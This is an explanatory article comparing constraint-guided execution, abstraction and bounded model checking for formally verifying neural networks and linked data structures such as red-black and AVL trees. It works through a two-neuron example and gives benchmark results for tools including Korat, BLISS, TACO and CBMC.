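# Verifying neural networks formally: constraint solving, abstraction and bounded model checking compared

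## What is verified, and three ways to verify it

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that it gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set, or to find an input for which it does not. The idea comes from ordinary software, and Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. The earliest translation of a neural network into logical constraints that Albarghouthi knows of dates from 2010. Since 2020 researchers have compared their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP.

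Programmers used the techniques behind these tools on other software before applying them to networks. They ran programs under the guidance of a constraint solver, replaced exact values with simpler sets that cover them, and turned a limited stretch of computation into a single logical formula. The strengths and weaknesses of each technique are well known for software data structures such as trees and lists. It is less obvious that they carry over to networks, because a network is an unusual program. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a network has many nonlinear assignments and typically no loops.

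### The network as a function

A feed-forward neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers x (the pixels of an image, say, or the readings of a robot's sensors) into another list f(x). It works in layers. If z₀ is the input, layer i computes

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ and the list bᵢ hold numbers fixed by training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Verification starts after training has ended, so all the W and b are known constants.

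Most networks discussed here use the ReLU, max(0, z), which acts separately on each neuron's weighted sum z. When z is positive, the ReLU is in its active phase and outputs z; when z is negative, it is in its inactive phase and outputs 0. At z = 0 both phases give the same result. Each phase is linear, so once the phase of every ReLU is known, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Urban (2025), in the lectures *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, writes a network with four ReLUs as a program of about a dozen lines, where each ReLU is a conditional that sets a variable to 0 if it is below 0. Four conditionals allow up to 16 paths through the program, and a network with a thousand ReLUs allows up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

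### Input-output properties

Turing could state exactly what his program should compute. Nobody can do this for a network that recognises cats, since there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, and Albarghouthi concludes that full correctness is an unrealistic goal for such networks. Verification settles for narrower statements of the form

x ∈ D_in implies f(x) ∈ D_out,

to use the notation of Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. D_in is the set of permitted inputs and D_out the set of acceptable outputs. Software engineers know the two halves as precondition and postcondition. A counterexample is a permitted input whose output falls outside D_out.

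The property that researchers have studied most is the robustness of a classifier around one image. Take a fixed image c and a network whose outputs are scores, one for each class, with the highest score deciding the label. Robustness within a distance ε means

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x) = argmax f(c),

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If ε is 0.1 and the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the property holds when no brightening or darkening of pixels by up to 0.1 each, in any combination, changes the predicted digit.

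In Albarghouthi's example of a rule for a controller, a network reads the state of the world around a robot and chooses whether the robot moves left, right, forward or backward. If there is an obstacle to the right, the network must not choose right. D_in contains every state with an obstacle on the right, and D_out contains every list of scores in which "right" does not have the highest score.

Robustness around c is what Singh and colleagues call a local property. It concerns the neighbourhood of one test image, so each image needs its own proof. The controller rule is global because it covers all states of a certain kind. A global property gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires inputs that are meaningful individually, such as a distance or an angle. Properties of image classifiers are mostly local because a single pixel has no such meaning. Either kind of proof covers only what someone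 thought to include in the property. A classifier proved robust to changes in brightness may still fail when the picture is rotated by a few degrees. Albarghouthi, among others, argues that choosing the right properties is harder than verifying them.

### Why testing is not enough

Running the network on sample inputs can refute a property by finding one counterexample, but it cannot prove that the property holds for every input. The brightness property above covers infinitely many images. Even if pixels may take only the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, each of the 784 pixels has at least 26 permitted values, which gives at least 26⁷⁸⁴ images, or more than 10¹¹⁰⁰. A million passed tests would leave almost all of them unchecked. The tester also cannot assume that the unchecked images behave like the sample. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep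 Neural Networks* that networks with good results on a large sample may still be vulnerable to inputs chosen by an attacker.

Testing takes little compute, so verification tools make use of it. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs simulations on a fixed number of inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

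### Four criteria for comparing methods

A verification method can return one of three results: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness is computationally hard, because deciding such properties for ReLU networks is in general NP-complete, and a complete tool that reaches its time limit still returns "unknown", just as an incomplete one might. Even a sound method's proof may not hold for the program that actually runs, because many proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the program uses rounded arithmetic.

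Expressiveness is the range of networks and properties that a method can handle. For example, a network that predicts house prices might be required never to lower the price when the floor area increases. A violation can only be found by comparing two runs of the network. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the language VNN-COMP uses to state properties, could not express such a requirement directly because it assumes one network with one input and one output. Researchers worked around this by merging several copies of a network into one file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that merging prevents solvers from sharing computed bounds between the copies, and that the verified file is no longer the one in use. Their version 2.0 supports multiple networks, conditions on hidden layers and explicit number types.

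More expressive properties can also be much harder to decide. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum and should never predict a gain in energy. Energy depends on the square of the speed, so the property is outside linear arithmetic. The best known algorithms for formulas with polynomials take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm can decide every formula if exponentials and logarithms are also allowed. Much of the field therefore stays with ReLUs and linear conditions.

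Scalability is how large a network, and how large a set of inputs, a method can handle in acceptable time. Manino and colleagues say that state-of-the-art methods can verify robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult. These figures are at best a rough guide. The worst-case computation time grows with the number of nonlinear units, but the property and the way the network was trained also matter, because a ReLU that stays in one phase for all permitted inputs adds no difficulty.

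### What the solvers decide

Neural network verification relies mainly on three kinds of solver. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that can include statements about numbers or other data, such as x + 3y ≤ 10. A linear-programming solver decides whether some choice of real numbers satisfies every linear inequality in a list, and it can also find the largest value of a weighted sum of those numbers subject to the inequalities.

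The last of these is fast and can run in polynomial time, but it cannot express "or". Describing a ReLU requires an "or", because either z is positive and the output is z, or z is not positive and the output is 0. Most of the difficulty of verifying ReLU networks comes from this, and the families of methods differ largely in how they handle it.

### Three families of methods

Constraint-guided execution means running a program or network on partly chosen or symbolic inputs while constraints rule out branches that no permitted input reaches. It is a descriptive label for several techniques that the literature usually treats separately. One enumerates inputs using an invariant, a condition that every valid input must meet. *Korat*, by Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov, describes a tool for testing Java programs that uses a method's precondition to generate all valid inputs up to a small size,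 leaving out duplicates that differ only in form. The tool then runs the method on each input and checks the result. Another technique is symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, records the condition attached to each branch, and drops a path when a solver finds its conditions contradictory. The corresponding technique for networks is case splitting on ReLUs, which fixes the phase of one ReLU, checks whether any permitted input is still possible, and continues with the next.

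Abstraction replaces exact sets of values with simpler sets that contain them and are easier to compute with. Urban illustrates it with a shopping bill of €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85. Rounding the prices up to 10, 40, 25 and 5 gives a total of €80, so a customer with €80 certainly has enough. A customer with €78 cannot tell from the rounded total whether that is enough, although the true bill is €75.60. For a network, the simplest abstraction, bound propagation, gives each neuron an interval and computes upper and lower limits layer by layer. The result covers every real output, so the method is sound. It may also cover outputs that never occur, so a failed proof does not show that the property is false. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) abstracts the network itself, replacing it with a smaller one chosen so that a proof for the smaller network also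 holds for the original. Combining abstraction with case splits can make it complete, and the developers of PyRAT, one of the VNN-COMP tools, claim completeness for ReLU networks on that basis.

Bounded model checking unrolls a system for a fixed number of steps k and writes the result as one formula. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the formula as satisfiable exactly when there is a counterexample of size k or smaller. The method misses counterexamples that need more steps, so it is incomplete for programs in general. This limit matters little for a feed-forward network, because the number of layers is fixed and every loop runs a known number of times, so unrolling can cover the whole computation. It matters again when a controller acts on its surroundings repeatedly. To set up the check in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks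 using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), the user replaces each concrete input with a placeholder for an arbitrary number, adds an "assume" statement that restricts the inputs to D_in, and states the required output as the condition to check.

Verifiers can be grouped in other ways. Liu and colleagues sort them by whether they use reachability, optimisation or search. Albarghouthi divides them into constraint-based and abstraction-based methods, which puts case splitting and the one-formula approach in the same group.

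### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show the families at work. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x), y = h1 − h2.

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.25. It is plainly true, since h1 and h2 are always equal and y is always 0.

For x in [−1, 1], interval analysis gives the interval [0, 1] for both h1 and h2. The bounds on their difference y come from combining the largest h1 with the smallest h2, and the reverse, so y lies in [−1, 1]. The upper limit of 1 is above 0.25, so the analysis is inconclusive. Because the separate intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same input, the interval for y includes the case h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, which no x produces.

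Halving the input range helps here. For x in [−1, 0], both neurons output 0 and the proof is immediate. For a piece of width w on the positive side, the analysis gives y in [−w, w], so cutting [0, 1] into quarters lowers the upper limit to 0.25 and completes the proof with five pieces in all. This works only because the property has some slack. The property y ≤ 0 is also true, but no finite number of halvings would prove it, because some piece of nonzero width would always contain positive values of x.

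Splitting on phases gives an exact answer. Two ReLUs with two phases each make four cases:

| Phase of h1 | Phase of h2 | Possible x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − x = 0 |
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| active | inactive | x = 0 only | x − 0 = 0 |
| inactive | active | x = 0 only | 0 − x = 0 |

In every case y = 0, which is stronger than the property requires. The mixed cases are possible only at x = 0, where the phases meet. In a program like Urban's, which tests whether the value is below 0, they are impossible, so symbolic execution has two paths to follow instead of four. Besides splitting the cases, the proof has to keep the equations h1 = x and h2 = x so that the two terms cancel. If the analyst fixed both phases as active and then went back to intervals, h1 and h2 would again lie in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 1].

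Some abstractions also preserve that kind of link. In one of Urban's examples, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 has to give its first output a higher score than its second. Interval analysis puts the scores in [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap, so it raises a false alarm. Expressing each neuron as a weighted sum of the inputs narrows the ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which no longer overlap, and this proves the property.

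Bounded model checking turns the whole computation, together with the negation of the property, into a single formula:

```
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
and (if x > 0 then h1 = x) and (if x ≤ 0 then h1 = 0)
and (if x > 0 then h2 = x) and (if x ≤ 0 then h2 = 0)
and y = h1 − h2
and y > 0.25
```

The last line describes a violation, so a solution of the formula would be a counterexample. An SMT solver finds that none exists, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property is proved. VNN-COMP uses the same convention, which is easy to misread. The solver does much the same case analysis as in the table, but it is a general-purpose program with no special knowledge of networks.

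Changing the output to y = h1 − 0.5 · h2 makes the property false, and the solver can return x = 1 with y = 0.5 as a counterexample. Interval analysis of the altered network gives y in [−0.5, 1], with the same upper limit as for the original network, where the property was true.

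## Trees and lists in software: execution guided by constraints

In the two-neuron network, two of the four phase combinations could occur only at a single point. Linked data structures in ordinary software have far more impossible combinations, and a checker that discards them early avoids most of its work.

A red-black tree, which Java's standard library uses for sorted sets, is a typical case. Each node holds a key, a colour and two pointers, left and right. A pointer leads either to another node or to null, meaning nothing. The Java language allows any assignment of these pointers, including one that makes a node its own child. Rosner, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2015), in *BLISS*, list five conditions that a red-black tree must meet:

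- the keys are in order, with smaller ones to the left of a node and larger ones to the right;
- every node is red or black;
- the root is black;
- a red node never has a red child;
- all paths from the root down to an empty position contain the same number of black nodes.

Programmers often write such a structural invariant as a routine named repOk, which walks through the structure and returns true or false. The repOk that Boyapati and colleagues give for a plain binary tree starts at the root and keeps a set of the nodes it has visited. It returns false as soon as a pointer leads to a node already in the set, because the structure then contains a loop or a node with two parents. Finally, it compares the number of visited nodes with the size stored in the tree. For a red-black tree, repOk must also check colours and keys.

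Very few pointer assignments form a valid binary tree. With three nodes there are seven pointers, two for each node's children and one to the root. Each can be null or point to one of the three nodes, which gives 4⁷ = 16,384 assignments. Only five shapes of binary tree have three nodes, and the nodes can be arranged in each shape in six ways, so 30 assignments are valid, about one in 550. With seven nodes there are 429 shapes and about 3.5 × 10¹³ assignments. The red-black conditions are stricter still, since only the balanced shape among the five with three nodes has a valid colouring.

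### Korat: skipping what repOk did not read

Korat takes repOk and a description of the available nodes and field values. The description fixes the scope, the limit on size within which the check is exhaustive. Korat starts with every pointer set to null and repeats three steps:

1. Run repOk on the current candidate and record which fields it reads, in order.
2. If repOk returns true, keep the candidate as a test input.
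3. Move the last field that repOk read to its next value. If that field has no values left, reset it and move the field read before it.

A field that repOk did not read cannot have affected the result. Step 3 therefore skips all candidates that differ from the last one only in unread fields. Korat also skips candidates that differ from another only in the names of their nodes.

With two nodes, N0 and N1, there are five pointers with three values each, or 3⁵ = 243 candidates. In the first candidate the root is null. repOk reads the root and the stored size, finds that an empty tree cannot have size 2, and returns false. It has not looked at the four child pointers, so this one run settles all 81 candidates with an empty root. Korat then sets the root to N0. When the left pointer of N0 leads back to N0, repOk fails after reading two fields, and another 27 candidates are settled. A root of N1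 would only give the same trees with the names exchanged. The whole search comes to 16 runs:

| Root | N0.left | N0.right | Candidates | Runs of repOk | Trees found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| null | any | any | 81 | 1 | 0 |
| N0 | null | null | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| N0 | null | N0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| N0 | null | N1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| N0 | N0 | any | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| N0 | N1 | null | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| N0 | N1 | N0 or N1 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
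| N1 | any | any | 81 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 227 candidates that Korat never runs, 81 have N1 as the root and 146 differ from a candidate it did run only in fields that repOk did not read. For seven nodes, Korat generated all 429 trees in less than a second.

To test a method that removes a node, Korat pairs every tree it has generated with each of that tree's nodes, which gives 15 inputs for trees of three nodes. It runs the method on each pair and checks that the node is gone and that the result still passes repOk. If all 15 runs pass, the method is correct on every tree with three nodes, but it could still fail on trees with four.

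A SAT solver can search the same space if the programmer writes the invariant as a logical formula. Korat generated test cases much faster than the Alloy Analyzer, which works this way, although Boyapati and colleagues had expected the opposite. *An Empirical Study of Structural Constraint Solving Techniques*, by Siddiqui and Khurshid, compared Korat with a model checker, a symbolic execution tool and Alloy on three kinds of list and three kinds of tree. It also found that Korat, the specialised solver, was faster and needed the fewest changes to the code. Khurshid is one of Korat's developers, so the confirmation is not quite independent.

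### Choosing a pointer only when the program reads it

Korat runs the method on one concrete tree at a time, while symbolic execution can cover many inputs in a single run. For example, when a method searches a tree for a number x, one path covers every tree whose root holds x, and the other paths cover the trees whose root holds a different number.

Pointers are harder to treat like this, because the SMT solver that checks each path has no built-in definition of a valid tree. Symbolic PathFinder, a tool for Java programs, uses lazy initialisation, which leaves every pointer open until the program reads it, then tries null, each existing node of the right type, and a new node whose own fields are open. If a method starts at a root N0 and reads its right pointer, that pointer can be null, N0 itself or a new node N1. If the method goes on to read the right pointer of N1, that pointer can be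 null, N0, N1 or a new node N2. Pointers that the method never reads stay open, so one partial tree represents every way of completing it.

Some of these cases contain loops. To discard them, the tool needs a repOk that can run on an unfinished tree. The simplest solution is a hybrid version that skips open pointers and returns true unless it finds something wrong. This catches every loop and every node with two parents, but it can check little about balance. For a breadth-first traversal of red-black trees with up to 13 nodes, Symbolic PathFinder kept 1,033,411 structures, the same number as for plain binary trees. Only 1,767 of them can be red-black trees. The traversal never reads the colours, so the hybrid check cannot use them.

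### BLISS: bounds and satisfiability checks

BLISS adds three filters to lazy initialisation. One is a set of field bounds, already used in an earlier version of the method, that a separate tool computes in advance. The tool numbers the nodes row by row from the top and lists the values each pointer takes in at least one valid structure within the scope. In binary trees with up to four nodes, the right pointer of N0 can be null, N1 or N2. It can never be N0, so the loop from the example above no longer arises. A stricter invariant gives tighter bounds. In a complete tree, where every level is full except perhaps the last, the right pointer of N0 can only be null or N2.

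BLISS also tightens the bounds as it builds the tree. Once the left child of N0 is N1, the right child of N0 can only be N2.

The third filter is a SAT solver, which takes the pointers fixed so far and the full invariant and checks whether any completion exists within the scope. Suppose a node in a red-black tree has no left child, and its right child has a child of its own. The path to the missing left child has no black nodes below the parent, so the right child must be red. The right child's own child cannot be red, because the invariant forbids two red nodes in a row, or black, because the path through it would then have one black node too many. No colouring satisfies the invariant, so BLISS discards this partial tree and every extension of it.

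If the bounds are correct, none of the filters removes a structure that could still become valid. Rosner and colleagues prove this for the algorithms, but not for their code. BLISS needs the invariant both as a routine and as a logical formula, and the proof also assumes that these two versions agree.

They tested 32 methods from six Java classes, with 4 GB of memory and a ten-hour limit per analysis. The table gives times in minutes and seconds at the largest scope that plain lazy initialisation could finish. The last column gives the largest scope that any variant finished; they tried no scope above 20.

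| Structure and method | Scope (nodes) | Lazy initialisation | Fastest variant with filters | Largest scope reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-black tree, breadth-first traversal | 13 | 179:10 | 0:56 | 17 |
| Red-black tree, search for an element | 16 | 174:47 | 13:57 | 19 |
| Red-black tree, removal | 11 | 417:00 | 235:39 | 11 |
| AVL tree, breadth-first traversal | 12 | 49:00 | 0:09 | 20 |
| AVL tree, removal | 7 | 117:33 | 18:01 | 8 |
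| Binomial heap, breadth-first traversal | 14 | 171:59 | 0:01 | 20 |
| Plain binary tree, breadth-first traversal | 11 | 3:51 | 1:00 | 12 |
| Linked list, removal | 20 | 0:18 | 0:18 | 20 |

AVL trees are another kind of balanced search tree, and a binomial heap is a priority queue built from several trees. The largest gains were on structures with strict invariants and methods that only traverse them. Removal changes the tree as it runs, and even with all the filters its analysis on AVL trees stopped at eight nodes. On the largest red-black trees, the SAT checks did more harm than good. BLISS ran out of memory at 11 nodes, while the analysis finished with field bounds alone. Plain binary trees and lists gained little or nothing, because the hybrid repOk already detects every impossible binary tree and the list methods took only seconds to begin with.

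A check can miss an error if its scope is a few nodes too small. The binomial heap method that extracts the smallest element, for example, has a bug that appears only in heaps with at least 13 nodes. With a scope of exactly 13, plain lazy initialisation found the bug in 34 seconds and BLISS found it in 16. A user who does not know the critical size might choose a larger scope, and at 20 nodes plain lazy initialisation took 20:53 and BLISS took 1:44.

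None of these times includes computing the field bounds. On a cluster of 16 computers, that took about 41 minutes for red-black trees with up to 20 nodes and almost three hours for AVL trees. Rosner and colleagues argue that the extra time is acceptable because the same bounds serve every method of a class. That is reasonable for a widely used library, but less so for a data structure that someone wants to check once.

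### Arrays: path exploration against bounded model checking

*CPBPV* (Collavizza, Rueher and Van Hentenryck, 2008) compares its path explorer directly with bounded model checkers, whereas the comparisons so far were between tools of the same family. The test programs are small and mostly work on arrays. The explorer executes a program symbolically for a fixed array length. At the end of each path, it looks for a solution that satisfies all of that path's constraints but violates the required result.

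Binary search shows how this works. The program looks for a value v in a sorted array t by comparing it with the middle element and continuing in one half. For an array of length 8, it first compares v with t[3]. If they are equal, the program returns 3, and CPBPV confirms that this is correct for all arrays in which t[3] = v. CPBPV then explores the two remaining cases, where v is smaller or larger than t[3]. Collavizza and colleagues also planted an error that makes the program continue in the left half even when v is larger. On that faulty path, the program next compares v with t[1]. CPBPV immediately drops the case t[1] = v, because the array is sorted and v is greater than t[3]. After 0.025 seconds, it returned a counterexample, an array that contains v although the program reports that it does not.

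Their main rival was CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs that relies on a SAT solver.

| Program | Array length | CPBPV | CBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search, correct | 8 | 1.08 s | 1.37 s |
| Binary search, correct | 16 | 1.69 s | 1.43 s |
| Binary search, correct | 32 | 4.04 s | stopped after 6,692 s |
| Binary search, correct | 256 | 1,732 s | no result |
| Binary search, with error | 8 | 0.03 s | 1.38 s |
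| Binary search, with error | 128 | 0.24 s | 189 s |
| Bubble sort | 16 | 2.97 s | 2.01 s |
| Bubble sort | 32 | no result | 6.10 s |
| Bubble sort | 64 | no result | 37.65 s |

Binary search suits path exploration because it has few possible paths. In an array of length n, the search can end at one of n positions or in one of n + 1 gaps, which makes 513 paths for length 256. The sorted order rules out all other paths. The bubble sort benchmark starts from an array in decreasing order, so it has a single path and there is nothing to prune. CPBPV failed on that benchmark because its recursive implementation ran out of stack space.

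One program in the test suite, which has no array, classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. Its nested conditions leave only ten possible paths. CPBPV verified it in 0.29 seconds and CBMC in 0.82. When Collavizza and colleagues planted an error, CPBPV found it in 0.06 seconds, but CBMC found it only after one of CBMC's developers recommended a different option. With that option, CBMC could prove the correct version only by assuming that sums of side lengths do not overflow (exceed the largest number the computer can store).

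The times are less directly comparable than they seem, because CPBPV ignores paths on which a number would leave its permitted range and so can miss overflow errors. Both tools may also have changed since 2008. The measurements still show that constraint-guided execution does well when a program's conditions exclude most paths, while a single formula for the whole program can do better when they exclude none.

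### A neural network as the pruner

BLISS needs precomputed bounds and a second version of the invariant. In 2022, Molina, Ponzio and colleagues tried to avoid both by training a small neural network to recognise partial structures that can never become valid (*Learning to Prune Infeasible Paths in Generalized Symbolic Execution*). The network takes one number for each field, with special codes for open and unexplored fields, and outputs a single classification of the structure. Symbolic PathFinder first applies the hybrid repOk, then runs the network on the structures that pass.

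The training data come from a symbolic run of repOk. When repOk accepts a structure, the tool reopens some of the structure's fields at random. The result is feasible because the original structure is one way to complete it. When repOk rejects a structure, the tool fills in some of the open fields. The result is infeasible because the fields that caused the rejection have not changed.

Networks trained in this way detected 98.5% of the impossible structures on average, against 89.6% for the hybrid repOk alone. About 5% of the structures they rejected were possible. For larger scopes, where a symbolic run of repOk takes too long, Molina and colleagues built training examples with the data structure's insertion and deletion methods. These networks were much less reliable, and on average more than a third of their rejections were wrong.

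If the network accepts an impossible structure, the tool wastes time on it and may report a false alarm, but if the network rejects a possible one, the tool abandons every path that begins there and misses any errors on those paths. A run that reports no violation therefore doesn't prove that none exists, even within the scope, so the method is unsound. Molina and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for generating tests and estimating running times, where an incomplete search is acceptable. A counterexample is still useful, because the user can run the program on it and see whether it fails.

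In some cases the network discarded many valid structures. For removal from red-black trees with up to nine nodes, it cut the time from 40:14 to 5:40, partly because it skipped valid structures, keeping only 28% of them. For insertion into AVL trees with up to six nodes, it kept every valid structure and cut the time from 2:54 to 0:06. On average, it kept 84% of valid structures over all methods and scopes. On a breadth-first traversal of binomial heaps with up to 13 nodes, the network kept 6 of the 14 valid structures and took almost five minutes, while BLISS, on a different computer, kept all 14 and took about a second.

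### Why pruning works on these structures

All these methods depend on invariants whose failure can be detected early, from a few fields. A node that is its own left child makes a tree invalid whatever the other pointers are, and repOk needs only two reads to detect this. The order in which the programmer puts the checks also matters. Siddiqui and Khurshid note that Korat gives correct results for any repOk, but runs faster when repOk reads as few fields as possible before returning. If repOk read every field first, Korat would have no unread fields to exploit, and in the example with two nodes it would have to run most of the 162 candidates whose root is not N1.

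It also helps if the program under test reads only a small part of its data structure. A search in a balanced tree follows one branch and leaves the rest unspecified, so each partial structure represents a family of trees. For searches in AVL trees with up to 15 nodes, lazy initialisation kept 32,767 partial structures and BLISS kept 511.

Conditions that involve many fields at once are harder. The rule about black nodes depends on paths in different parts of the tree, so an ordinary repOk may have to examine nearly all of it before finding a violation. A SAT solver can detect the conflict while much of the tree is still open, but BLISS then has to call the solver on almost every partial structure. For plain binary trees with up to 11 nodes, where there were no such conflicts to detect, these calls increased the breadth-first traversal time from 1:00 to 2:44.

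## Trees and lists in software: bounded checking and abstraction

A bounded model checker gives a solver one formula that covers all paths up to a chosen length, instead of exploring paths one at a time. *Analysis of Invariants for Efficient Bounded Verification*, by Galeotti, Rosner and colleagues, describes TACO, a tool that does this for Java methods on linked data structures.

The user supplies the method, the invariant of its class and a specification of what the method should achieve. The user also sets two limits: the scope and the number of times each loop may run. TACO replaces every loop with that many copies of its body, then builds a formula with three parts:

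```
the structure satisfies the invariant before the call
and the method runs on it to the end
and afterwards the invariant or the specification fails
```

As with the two-neuron network, a solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the method is correct within both limits.

TACO uses one true/false variable in its SAT encoding for each possible target of each pointer. In a list with three nodes, each node's next pointer can point to any of the three nodes or to null, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 variables. One of them, for example, is true when N0.next is N1. For n nodes there are n(n + 1) variables per pointer field, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

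### Removing variables before solving

Many of these variables can never be true. Suppose the nodes of the list are numbered in order. Then N0.next cannot be N2, and no pointer can lead to a lower-numbered node, which rules out four of the 12 variables. A node that points to itself would form a loop, which rules out three more. TACO can replace all seven with "false", leaving the solver five variables for this field.

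Fixing the numbers is a form of symmetry breaking, which lets TACO, like Korat, avoid examining structures that differ only in their nodes' names. For general structures, TACO orders nodes by their lowest-numbered parent, and children of the same parent by the order in which the class declares its fields. For a binary tree, this gives the same row-by-row numbering as in BLISS. Galeotti and colleagues prove that every counterexample has a renamed copy that follows this order, so the restriction hides no errors.

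Impossible pointer values are much harder to identify in a red-black tree. TACO therefore tests each value separately, using the SAT solver to look for a valid structure that contains it within the scope. If there is none, the variable for that value is set to "false". The values that remain are the field bounds that BLISS also uses. The tests are independent, so a cluster of 16 computers could share them. Any test that took longer than two minutes went back in the queue and was rerun with the tighter bounds found in the meantime. On average this removed over 70% of the variables. For red-black trees with ten nodes, the number of variables fell from 650 to 200 in about three minutes of computing.

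Galeotti and colleagues compared TACO with a version that lacks both improvements and with JForge, a similar tool from MIT. They allowed ten passes through each loop and ten hours per analysis. The table gives times for seven nodes in minutes and seconds. The largest scope they tried was 17.

| Structure and method | JForge | TACO without improvements | TACO | Largest scope TACO finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
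| Linked list, removal | 21:51 | 0:27 | 0:06 | 17 |
| Red-black tree, search | 117:49 | 276:49 | 0:10 | 17 |
| Red-black tree, insertion | out of memory | over 10 hours | 8:44 | 7 |
| AVL tree, search | 190:10 | 27:06 | 0:06 | 17 |
| AVL tree, insertion | out of memory | 335:51 | 0:34 | 15 |
| Binomial heap, insertion | over 10 hours | 391:10 | 8:08 | 12 |

Computing the bounds added at most 1:13 to these times. As with BLISS, methods that change a tree were much harder than methods that only search it.

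The binomial heap class came from a published benchmark, and Galeotti and colleagues expected it to be free of errors. TACO found a bug in the method that extracts the smallest element. The bug appears only in heaps with at least 13 nodes. With a scope of 12 nodes, where the bug cannot occur, TACO was still running after ten hours. With a scope of 15, it found the bug in 44 minutes. A solver can stop as soon as it finds a bug, but it has to rule out every candidate to show that there is none.

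With only four passes per loop, the search took 53 seconds, and computing the bounds took another 20 minutes. JForge and the model checker Java PathFinder found nothing in an hour, and Kiasan, a symbolic execution tool, ran out of memory. But the path explorers that Rosner and colleagues tested later did find the same bug in under a minute when given the right scope, so these results don't settle whether solving formulas works better than exploring paths.

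### How a heap gets into CBMC

CBMC can treat a number as arbitrary but not a pointer, so its users build the input with the program's own routines. To check removal from an AVL tree, they start with an empty tree, insert any number of arbitrary values up to the scope, remove one value, and check the invariant. The formula then contains a copy of the insertion routine, including its rebalancing code, for every node. Insertions alone cannot produce every valid red-black tree, so for structures like these the user also has to add removals.

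Ponzio, Godio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Bounded Model Checking of Heap-Manipulating Programs using Tight Field Bounds*, generate the pointers directly. Their C code allocates a pool of nodes and sets each pointer through a series of arbitrary yes/no choices. An "assume" statement then discards every result that repOk rejects. Field bounds shorten the series by ruling out some values. For the root's left pointer in an AVL tree with up to four nodes, they reduce the five possible values to two, null and N1.

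The next table gives the largest scope CBMC finished with each method within one hour and 16 GB of memory. None exceeded 20.

| Structure and method | Insertion routines | Direct generation | Direct generation with field bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singly linked list, removal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Circular list, removal | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| List with a cache of spare nodes, removal | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| AVL tree, insertion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
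| AVL tree, removal | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Red-black tree, insertion | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Red-black tree, removal | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Binomial heap, insertion | 5 | 13 | 13 |

For red-black trees and binomial heaps, most of the gain comes from dropping the insertion routines. Field bounds add little, cutting the time for heap insertion at 13 nodes from 640 to 523 seconds. The bounds help more with AVL trees and the two more complicated lists. CBMC also found the 13-node bug by direct generation, in 576 seconds without bounds and 535 with them, but it ran out of memory at six nodes when it used insertion routines.

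Ponzio and colleagues also found a more efficient way to compute the bounds. Instead of testing pointer values one by one, their algorithm repeatedly has the solver find a valid structure with at least one pointer value that has not occurred before. It records all the pointer values in that structure and stops when no such structure remains. The solver reuses information from earlier queries. For red-black trees with up to 20 nodes, this took about nine minutes on one computer, against 39 minutes for TACO's method on a cluster of nine. The cluster was faster only for AVL trees with 20 nodes.

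Even so, CBMC performed much worse than TACO on some tasks. TACO verified AVL insertion for 12 nodes in 22 minutes on a machine with 2 GB of memory, while CBMC used up 16 GB at six nodes. TACO applies the bounds to the formula's variables, whereas in CBMC they only shorten the C code that builds the input.

### The small-scope hypothesis

Bounded checking is useful for finding bugs if most errors show up on some small input, an assumption called the small-scope hypothesis. Galeotti and colleagues in effect tested it by automatically planting errors in three methods, for instance by changing an operator. TACO detected all 162 faulty versions with inputs of at most seven nodes. In the method that extracts the smallest element of a binomial heap, three nodes were enough to detect each of the 50 planted errors.

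Exposing the real error in that same method takes 13 nodes, in trees of one, four and eight, and at least four passes through a loop. The experiment with planted errors in this method allowed only three passes, because JForge ran out of memory beyond that, so it would have missed the real error at any scope. Planted errors may be a poor guide to real ones. A changed operator tends to break ordinary cases, whereas an error that survives in published code has already got past whatever tests people ran. One such bug is weak evidence of how common they are, but it refutes any rule that a scope of 10 or 12 is always sufficient.

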